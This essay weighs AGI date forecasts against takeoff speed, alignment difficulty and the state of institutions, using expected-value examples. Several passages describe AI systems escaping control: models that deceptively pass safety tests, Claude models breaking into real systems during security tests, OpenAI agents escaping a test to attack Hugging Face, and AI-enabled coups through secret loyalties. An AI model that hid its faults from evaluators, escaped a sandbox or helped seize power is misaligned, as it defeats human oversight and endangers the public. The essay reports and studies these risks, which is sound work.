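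But date forecasts increasingly depend on the same unknown, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for example, was a response to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. If that acceleration fades, their date will probably be too early, and if it strengthens, the date could be too late. Forecasts of distant milestones are affected most, because AI's effect on research has more time to change the result. A forecaster can avoid the problem only by dating milestones that come before AI has much effect on research, and several of those have already passed.

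A poor forecast of takeoff speed can also be more useful than a perfect forecast of the date. Suppose a funder can fund either a safety method for use in an emergency or a team to study advanced systems as they appear. The method is worth 6 units in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one. The team is worth 8 in a slow takeoff but nothing in a fast one, because it has no time to learn. If both speeds are equally likely, each project has an expected value of 4. Following a forecaster who is right about the speed 65% of the time would raise the expected value to 4.9. A perfect forecast of the date would add nothing, since neither payoff depends on it.

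The same forecaster would be useless to a funder who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%. A forecast of "fast" would raise that chance only to about 32%, and the team would remain the better choice unless the chance rose above 50%. To change this funder's decision, a forecaster would have to be right more than 80% of the time. So the objection is strongest against people who already lean heavily towards one speed, and they could reasonably stop studying the question and act.

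Funders and governments could instead watch for signs of acceleration and respond to them. AI companies hold much of the information this requires, and they publish it voluntarily and in different forms. The information can also be misleading. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

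Watching the pace of progress may not be enough, even with better data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 the effect shrinks. In this model, the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1. Governments would learn more from measuring how strongly each generation of AI helps build the next. They would also need to decide in advance what result would make them act, because a two-month takeoff could be over before they agreed on what the measurements meant.

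## Alignment difficulty as the more important variable

A two-month takeoff would be much less dangerous if today's safety methods already worked on AI far more capable than people. If no method could ever work, a ten-year takeoff would only delay the catastrophe. The two trustees might therefore ask how hard alignment is before arguing further about dates or speeds.

### The best plan at each level of difficulty

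Even if the trustees came to agree that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2035, they couldn't choose a plan, because they wouldn't know which of the three cases in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) they are in.

| How hard alignment is | Main danger | What the foundation should fund first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: existing methods are nearly enough | People misuse AI or use it to gain too much power | Work on misuse and the distribution of power |
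| Moderately hard: a large research effort could solve it | Companies build very capable AI before anyone finishes the research | Technical research |
| Close to infeasible in the time available | Nobody can control the AI that companies build | A campaign to halt development |

Anthropic said that in the easiest case it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks of AI, such as changes in power between countries. In the intermediate case, it expected safety research to have an outsized effect. In the worst case, it would gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and warn of the danger. The company strictly defined the worst case as one with essentially no solution, but it also described a "near-pessimistic" version in which the world halts AI progress while safety research continues.

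The difficulty of alignment can also determine whether an action helps or harms. Anthropic argued that it needed to build highly capable models because some dangers appear only in them. In a discussion of the three cases, one commenter pointed out that this is fine if alignment is nearly automatic, but very risky if alignment is close to impossible and deception appears abruptly. Anthropic's "portfolio approach" of funding work on every case at once doesn't remove the conflict, because the company must still choose whether to build such a model.

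Outsiders' judgments of Anthropic also depend on how hard they think alignment is. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. To someone who thinks they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim for every developer. A researcher deciding whether to work there needs a view on alignment difficulty more than a view on whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2035.

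In 2023 Anthropic took no strong position on which case was true. Its more recent safety documents rate particular models, which is a different question, but two of its researchers have published their own views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment to that of building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo and that researchers have seen little evidence against this. His colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than he had ever been, but that aligning superintelligence was an unsolved problem.

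Both views fall mostly within the intermediate case, where alignment research does the most good. This may partly be a selection effect, since people who think the problem is trivial or hopeless have less reason to take a job working on it.

### Would ten years with AGI be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. As Shlegeris, who wrote about takeoff speeds, understands him, Yudkowsky thinks humanity would still be doomed if the world stopped at AGI for ten years and used it to work out how to align superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees. He adds that if Yudkowsky is right, something extraordinary has to happen for anyone to align superintelligence, and that this crucial disagreement leads them to different strategies. Shlegeris, for example, thinks people can reduce the risk substantially by changing how companies behave,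 without relying much on governments.

A better forecast of the arrival date would not help the two sides agree, because the imagined ten-year pause begins whenever AGI arrives. Takeoff speed is harder to rule out as a cause, because Shlegeris lists their disagreement among those that come largely from different views of takeoff speed, even though the pause gives both sides the same amount of time.

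Another participant in the discussion thought Shlegeris had overstated Yudkowsky's position. In this participant's view, Yudkowsky would still think humanity would probably lose, but would give it noticeably better odds. He would doubt that researchers would do what was necessary to keep the AGI under control for so long, and that companies would direct it at the right problem, a kind of "technical philosophy" that might take more than ten years even with careful use of AI.

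A third participant thought investing 1,000 years in alignment would be a natural choice when the alternative might be extinction. One reply was that humanity might do best to take 1,000 years, but that ten years could still be by far the best goal to pursue, because people have some chance of getting that long.

The difference between what humanity should do and what one person should do also came up in a discussion of probabilities. One participant was about 60% confident that alignment needs difficult philosophical work that takes a long time and that people can only partly hand over to AI. They thought even a 15% chance of this made an indefinite pause basically necessary. The reply was that at 15%, a person might do more good by working on the other 85% of cases. If campaigning for a pause helps only in the 15% and technical research only in the 85%, then to be the better use of that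 person's time, campaigning has to do nearly six times as much good in its cases as research does in the others. At 60%, it has to do only two thirds as much.

### The assumptions that settle policy disputes

In a comment on Elmore's post, Matrice Jacobine passed on a complaint credited to the blogger nostalgebraist. Jacobine argued that much work on timelines depends on a few assumptions about questions such as whether computer hardware will keep improving at its historical rate and whether AI can rapidly improve its own software, and that forecasters then spend a lot of effort on secondary numbers that barely change the result. Jacobine thought they should study the assumptions instead, including whether technical alignment is easy.

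Alignment difficulty differs from the other items on that list. The speed of hardware progress helps determine when AGI arrives, but a forecaster can usually predict the date without any view on whether anyone will be able to control it. The complaint therefore has two parts. One is that forecasters work on the wrong inputs, which they could fix while still forecasting dates. The other is that the main policy disputes depend on alignment difficulty, which even a better date forecast would leave out.

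Jacobine's list of disputes supports the second part fairly well. One dispute is whether slowing AI down matters more than keeping the United States ahead of China. If alignment is easy, the first country to build superintelligence gets a system that follows its orders, so it matters a great deal which country is first. If alignment is close to infeasible, neither government would control what it built, and both would gain from slowing down. Another dispute is whether effective altruists should work for AI companies or against them, which depends on alignment difficulty in the way Mowshowitz describes. But Jacobine also lists the danger that companies will capture their regulators, and knowing exactly how hard alignment is might not resolve uncertainty about that.

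### Evidence from 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports the most encouraging result. The team had AI systems design training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods greatly reduced each failure while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the AI systems had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and one attempt, produced weaker methods. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from didn't help.

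This is good news about failures that people already know how to measure. Hubinger puts such problems at the easy end of Olah's scale, and expects the hard part to begin when AI does things too complex for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI research assistants could make that stage worse. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so automated work on them could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. The developers would then build a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. Leike reports that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025, despite concentrating on them for much of the year. He thinks researchers can partly avoid the problem, because they have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment.

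Other results from 2026 were less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes how the company tested the model, reports that when carrying out tasks on a computer, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other the company evaluated. That counts against the view that existing methods are enough. But Anthropic ran these tests before release and without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and an obvious fault is weak evidence of how common hidden ones are.

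Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk also rose slightly during the year. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's earlier judgement that a comparable model posed very low alignment risk. By September, the company was rating the risk "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after a series of security incidents. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5, even though that model had the best scores yet on the company's broadest alignment test, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

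Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of bad intentions. They are more informative about detection, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

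A low risk rating is also compatible with all three levels of difficulty. The rating is based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. A model that can't do much harm in secret poses little risk even if alignment is nearly infeasible. Anthropic lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

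Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence for these ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which concerns an earlier model, argues that some of Anthropic's reassurances go beyond what its tests can support, partly because the judges are AI models very similar to the one being tested. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the method of the August risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

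### Learning the difficulty too late

Forecasters can check their predictions of AI progress every few months, but the difficulty of alignment may stay hidden until it is too late to act, because a deceptive AI system would behave well in tests. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone built very powerful AI.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading good behaviour could be. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, 40% that it is moderately hard and 20% that it is close to infeasible. A new model has a 95% chance of passing its safety tests in the easy case. The chance is 60% in the moderate case, because the model's faults are often visible, and 90% in the worst case, because the model hides them.

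| Case | Before the tests | After the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 47.5% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 30% |
| Close to infeasible | 20% | 22.5% |

A clean result makes the easy case more likely, but it also makes the worst case slightly more likely. If the funder is choosing between technical research and a campaign to halt development, the result slightly favors the campaign.

This objection is a strong argument against moving all effort from forecasting dates to measuring difficulty. It is a weaker argument against the claim that difficulty changes the best action, because the funder has to act on some belief about difficulty even if the evidence is poor, and two funders with different beliefs will still choose differently.

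Researchers can also try to get evidence earlier. Hubinger wants them to make small models misaligned on purpose, so that they know what the fault is, and test whether their methods find and correct it. He also hopes that they can catch misalignment that a model's behaviour conceals by examining its internal workings. He argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but won't necessarily get better at avoiding thoughts about pretending. If such methods worked, a model from the worst case would pass much less than 90% of the time, so a pass would be stronger evidence of alignment.

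Leike's experience suggests that evidence about the easier part of the problem can arrive quickly. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive behaviour in new models to write an internal memo. Within six months, Anthropic's automated tests showed large improvements, and simple changes to training had nearly eliminated one worrying class of behaviour. He now says the memo aged badly. The improvement came while people could still read and understand what the models produced, so it can't show what will happen once they no longer can.

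### How much time the problem needs

The judgment that alignment is "close to infeasible in the time available" depends on a timeline estimate. Suppose alignment takes a fixed number of years of research, done in sequence, and people must finish it before AI does all AI research. Counting from the end of 2026, they would have nine years by the first trustee's date and nineteen by the second's.

| Research needed | First trustee (2035) | Second trustee (2045) |
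|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Fund the research | Fund the research |
| 12 years | Campaign for a delay of at least three years | Fund the research |
| 1,000 years | Campaign for an indefinite halt | Campaign for an indefinite halt |

The trustees need to settle the date only if the research takes between nine and nineteen years. Otherwise, the difficulty of the research alone determines the answer. Shlegeris and Yudkowsky can argue without mentioning a date because Yudkowsky's view, as Shlegeris describes it, is near the bottom row, where ten more years change little. But nobody knows how long the research will take, and a trustee who gives the middle row a substantial probability has good reason to care about both variables.

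AI may also do much of the alignment research. Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at this research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then solve the rest of the problem of aligning superintelligence. If he is right, a problem that would take people twelve years could be manageable by 2035, provided the model has enough time to work before other systems far surpass it. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that people would have to align the automated researcher first, and that a race between developers might leave it too little time.

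The difficulty of alignment can also change, whereas a forecast date seems fixed. Greenblatt told the AI publication Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the risk depends very heavily on how much people try. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only need to train away faults that are easy to detect. One critic replied that they would fail even then unless companies and governments took the danger of extinction more seriously.

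### Does the exact probability of catastrophe matter?

People in AI safety also spend a lot of time on "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Elmore wrote that once p(doom) is above about 5%, the exact levels of urgency and risk don't matter much, and that campaigners should focus on convincing people of how to handle the risk.

Whether Elmore is right depends on how much harm the remedy does. Suppose a policy would prevent a fifth of AI catastrophes but do as much harm as a 1% chance of catastrophe. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%, so someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support it. If it did as much harm as a 5% chance of catastrophe, the risk would have to be above 25%, and the same two people would disagree. Elmore's figure is plausible for measures that do little harm, such as independent safety tests.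 An indefinite pause could do great harm by delaying medicines and slowing growth, so a supporter of one may need a higher estimate of the risk, or more confidence that the pause would work.

The reasons behind a risk estimate often affect priorities more than its size does. In early 2024, Hubinger gave separate probabilities that three problems would prove catastrophic. He put misalignment that arises in a model's initial training on text at 5% to 10%, and harmful personas that emerge in later training at 10% to 15%. His highest figure, 20% to 25%, was for models that learn to seek power because developers train them on long real-world tasks. He has since cut the first figure to between 1% and 5%, which lowered his overall estimate, but he still considers training on long tasks the most worrying problem and wants to study it next. Someone else could reach the same total by assuming that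 alignment is easy and that companies will be careless, and would have little reason to fund Hubinger's research.

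## Who builds the first systems and the state of institutions

AI that reliably follows orders is safe only if the people giving the orders use it well, or if someone can stop them when they don't. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes the field as the study of how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. The two trustees could ask both questions without first agreeing whether AI will do all AI research by 2035 or by 2045.

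### How the leader changes the plan

Suppose the trustees want to make the leading developer more careful. They need some idea of who that will be.

| Who leads | Whom to persuade | What restrains the leader | Who might seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few US companies | Executives, boards, US and EU lawmakers | EU law if they sell in Europe, existing US law, their own promises | A company's leaders |
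| A US government project | The president, defence officials, Congress | The constitution, the courts, staff who refuse illegal orders | A president or military commander |
| Chinese developers | Chinese officials and company heads | Chinese law and, from outside, chip controls and diplomacy | Leaders who already face few checks |

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI models in Europe, but it exempts AI used only for defence or national security. It would have much less influence over AI development if the US government took over. Two trustees with the same timelines might fund different work depending on whether they expected this to happen. One who did might pay to train congressional committee staff, while one who expected companies to keep leading development might fund work on how their boards oversee them.

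The risk of concentrated power also takes a different form in each case. Coups have always needed the help of many people. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains, a government that harms its population too much may lose the support of its soldiers and police, who can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse particular orders. AI that did their jobs would weaken these checks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

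Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a company where an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model. Strict rules about who inside the company may use a new model would make a plot there harder. They would do much less against a president who commands the whole project. In that case, a law keeping people in the military chain of command might help more.

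*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company might make a brief lead permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its favor.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that difficult alignment wouldn't protect against coups, even though plotters need AI that obeys them. Plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

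This argument assumes that leaders have some choice about how they behave. Dafoe, who later moved to Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. If this competitive pressure is strong enough, replacing one leading company with another changes little.

The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace. These cases suggest that, for a funder, the difference between two US companies may matter less than the difference between a company and a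 state, though they don't show that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are equally careful.

### What a government can do with a warning

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. To act on a warning like this, a government has to find out what happened, examine the model, decide what to do and have the power to order it. If developers abroad pose the same danger, other governments have to act too. In a fast takeoff, all this might have to happen within weeks.

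The European Union has some of the strongest formal powers, but they took a long time to arrive. It agreed the AI Act in 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began in 2025. The European Commission could investigate and fine those developers only from 2 August 2026, days after the first report of the Hugging Face attack (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can also shut offending companies out of the EU market (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). A further regulation covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

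The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing. If a two-month takeoff had begun on 24 August, it would have ended before the Commission sent the second set of questions.

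It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because they occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. But the Commission's spokesman says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

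According to the same article, the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, has about 125 staff, and the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. A regulator's readiness therefore depends partly on who leads in AI development, because a foreign government can delay access to the models the regulator is supposed to inspect.

The main measure in the United States is a voluntary one-page White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to monitor models in training and use, with checks by an internal team and an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members will review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement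 mechanism, though the firm expects a separate Federal Trade Commission investigation to compel testimony and documents from AI companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells such assessments.

The United States and China have barely begun to coordinate. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims include sharing good methods for testing advanced models.

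AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

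Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before a crisis comes. That seems worth doing on any timeline. But while an incident channel lets one government warn the other, it doesn't give either the power to inspect a model or stop a training run.

### Planning for resilience without an AGI date

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on powers to halt development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their plan doesn't require an estimate of when AGI will arrive, because repairing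 software quickly and protecting critical services help against both current and future attackers.

The plan depends on how fast AI changes the world. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold over decades and judges that preparations for catastrophic risks are on track. If those effects arrived within two years of AGI, many of the slower preparations would be unfinished.

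Even so, people who reject the forecast can support much of the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the pair's policy conclusions may be correct, but its reason is that AI is so unusual that defences must keep up with adversaries' ability to attack. The reply also calls it critical that the United States and its allies keep control of the technology's direction. Better cyber defences are therefore a good candidate for a robust action, because both sides could fund them. They would be more likely to disagree about whether governments also need the power to stop an AI company.

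### Duties that begin at a capability

None of the main measures in place at the end of 2026 depends on anyone's forecast of AGI.

| Measure | What prompts action | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | A model's capabilities or a serious incident | It can close the EU market, but not halt training elsewhere |
| White House accord | Risks that internal checks or audits find | Only if the company's own board does |
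| US-China channel | A serious incident | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | A model's capabilities | Only if Anthropic chooses to stop |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Incidents involving its agents | Yes, by OpenAI's own decision |

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates are deadlines for the companies rather than predictions about AI.

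A capability threshold is the most deliberate way to plan without a forecast. A law or company policy specifies a dangerous ability that AI might develop, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability. Once a model reaches the threshold, whether in 2027 or 2047, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

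The AI Act uses a related method. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computation is much easier to measure than dangerous abilities, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, developers in 2026 could match a 2024 model that needed 10²⁵ calculations with about a ninth as many. The presumption wouldn't cover the new model, though the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold, but it has to keep up with improvements in algorithms.

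Safeguards raise the same problem, because they take time to build. A threshold that a model reaches on the day it becomes dangerous is too late for a developer that has prepared nothing. The threshold has to be lower, by a margin of:

Margin = yearly gain in capability × years needed to build the safeguards

Suppose a capability score rises by 15 points a year and the safeguards take eight months. The threshold should then be 10 points below the dangerous level. If 15 points was Anthropic's historical rate, the doubling that METR estimated in November would require a margin of 20 points, and METR's plausible range would require 13 to 30. A developer that kept the 10-point margin while progress doubled would reach the dangerous level in four months, when the safeguards would still need another four months of work.

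The calculation requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve over the next several months, but not an arrival date. Such a forecast is easier to check against recent progress than one for 2035 or 2045. But the recent pace will be misleading if progress accelerates after the developer has set the threshold.

A binding promise to stop makes a mistake about the pace less dangerous. In the example, a developer that has to pause until its safeguards are ready loses four months of progress, while one that carries on exposes everyone else to the danger for those four months.

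Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can still measure a model's capabilities without knowing when AGI will come, but how it responds to the results now depends on how close its competitors are.

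OpenAI's pauses in 2026 instead followed incidents. It paused after the Hugging Face attack and announced a wider pause in September after further trouble with its agents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pauses didn't require anyone to predict a date, but they came only after incidents had occurred, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

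### Do institutions improve with time?

Someone who thinks dates matter could reply that a later date would give governments longer to prepare and might bring a different leader. The EU's experience partly supports this. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a year earlier, the Commission would have had no power to investigate or fine the company under the Act. The Commission planned to rely on alerts from independent experts until those powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*).

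But institutions can weaken. Anthropic gave up its pledge in the same year the Commission gained its powers, and the EU has shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. A trustee who expects AI to do all AI research by 2045 can't assume governments will be ready just because they have more time.

Recent improvements have often come in response to events. The European Commission's November questions concerned the summer's incidents, and its panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and AI that improves itself. If governments learn mainly from incidents, ten quiet years could leave them less prepared than two years of visible but limited accidents. How many such accidents happen before AI becomes too powerful to stop depends on takeoff speed as well as on when that happens.

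Political choices also affect who leads. The United States recently tightened its limits on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and could loosen them again. Forecasting when China might overtake US companies therefore requires forecasting US policy. An early date narrows the possibilities because, as Levin pointed out, it would leave more of the important decisions to the current US administration.

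The date matters most to a funder when an institution needs more time to act than is left. The EU took about two years after agreeing its law to be able to enforce it. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect if there is no deliberate slowdown, a new law that took as long would come too late to govern its development. A funder who accepts their forecast would do better to help regulators use the powers they already have, perhaps by finding technical experts for the AI Office. The two trustees, whose dates are 2035 and 2045, also have time to campaign for a new law, and their ten-year disagreement gives neither a reason to vote against the campaign.

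## Whether the date is a cause of the other variables or a stand-in for them

Someone who learned that AGI would arrive in 2028 would also learn something about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and the identity of the leading developer, though critics who rank any of these above the date usually discuss them as separate questions. For example, today's companies would probably still be in the lead, and their systems would probably resemble today's. The date might matter because extra years change the world in which AGI arrives, or it might only be a clue to facts that people could study directly.

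### The dispute over architecture

Daniel Paleka raised this problem in a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post. He thought the arrival date of AGI, whether within 10 years or in 10 to 30, was closely correlated with whether the first dangerous models would resemble current ones. He warned that methods for studying the internal workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, might fail completely on another architecture, for reasons unrelated to deceptive AI. Of Anthropic's 2022 findings in this area, he thought only one might carry over: that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

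Wentworth agreed that the architecture was highly relevant. He even thought timelines research was useful mainly because it gathered evidence about which architecture would take off first. But he considered that question separate from the date, and thought most forecasters would do more good by asking it directly.

Adam Jermyn replied that the date helps to predict which architecture AGI will use. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be something like a transformer, whereas a later date leaves time for people to invent something else. Wentworth accepted the correlation but thought the causation ran the other way. If transformers are good enough to reach AGI, he argued, AGI will come early for that reason. He conceded that the time transformers need to reach AGI could affect whether another architecture overtakes them.

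Jermyn then gave an example in which the date changes for a reason unrelated to architecture. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, he would expect AGI much later. Researchers would have time to discover architectures that are more efficient in theory but far from practical today, and the first AGI would probably use one of them.

Wentworth could answer that forecasters should then study chip production. But a war or a recession could cause a similar delay and give researchers a similar number of extra years. When many different events matter because they change how much time researchers have, an estimate of that time is a convenient summary of them.

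The summary leaves out the reason for the delay, though. Suppose two researchers both expect AGI in 2045. One thinks transformers will stop improving, and the other thinks a treaty will prevent companies from training large ones until then. The first has good reason to stop studying the internal workings of transformers, while the second could sensibly continue.

Studying architecture directly also has a risk. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that anyone who works out which architecture will reach AGI first is also telling AI companies what to build. Unlike obscure theoretical results, such findings might be simple suggestions that a company could test quickly. A date alone would help companies much less.

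### What a stand-in is worth

The hypothetical foundation from earlier can show what it means for the date to be a stand-in for other variables. It was choosing between today's alignment methods and a campaign for a slowdown. Learning the date would not have helped it choose, because alignment was equally likely to be tractable at either date.

Now suppose that alignment has an 80% chance of being tractable if transformative AI arrives early, but only a 20% chance if it arrives late. This could be because early systems would resemble the ones researchers developed today's methods for. The payoffs stay the same, and early and late arrival are still equally likely.

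| What the foundation learns | What it does | Expected payoff | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Campaigns | 2 | |
| The date | Uses today's methods if early, campaigns if late | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| The difficulty | Uses today's methods if tractable, campaigns if hard | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both | The same as when it knows only the difficulty | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If the foundation learns that the date is early, today's methods have an expected payoff of 3.2 and the campaign has 1.4. If it learns that the date is late, today's methods have an expected payoff of 0.6 and the campaign has 2.6. Choosing the better option in each case gives an average of 2.9, which is 0.9 more than the foundation expects without the information.

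But once the foundation knows how difficult alignment is, learning the date would not change its choice, because today's methods are better whenever alignment is tractable and the campaign is better whenever it is hard. The date is useful only as a clue to the difficulty. If the correlation were weaker, with probabilities of 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, learning the date would be worth only 0.3. Paleka thought the real correlation was strong, but he gave no figure.

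A stand-in can still be useful when the thing it stands for is hard to observe. In the 80% and 20% case, a forecaster who is right about the date 70% of the time is worth about 0.33 units to the foundation. A study of alignment difficulty would have to be right about 63% of the time to be worth as much. A study could fall short of that if misaligned models behave well in tests.

The date also becomes more than a stand-in if the foundation can train new researchers, which has a value of 5 if transformative AI arrives late and 0 if it arrives early. Learning how difficult alignment is would then be worth 1.4, and learning the date too would add 0.5, because a foundation that knows alignment is hard would still want to know whether its trainees will be ready in time. Wentworth's advice to study the underlying facts directly therefore works best for choices between projects with short lead times.

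### What the extra years change

Forethought's January 2026 note describes how the world might differ if full automation of AI research came at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely a current US front-runner | Probably a US company or government project, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| AI safety field | Fairly rich, but with too little time to spend most of its money | Eight more years to grow and learn | Eighteen more years, but perhaps fewer good opportunities to spend money |
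| Use of AI | Fairly limited outside software | Widespread after years of adoption | A deep part of the economy and society |

Much of what happens in these scenarios depends on how much time there is before AGI. China needs years to build its own supply of advanced chips, governments need years to learn to use AI well, and new researchers need years of training. Even someone who knew exactly which architecture would reach AGI first would need to know the date to predict how far these changes had gone.

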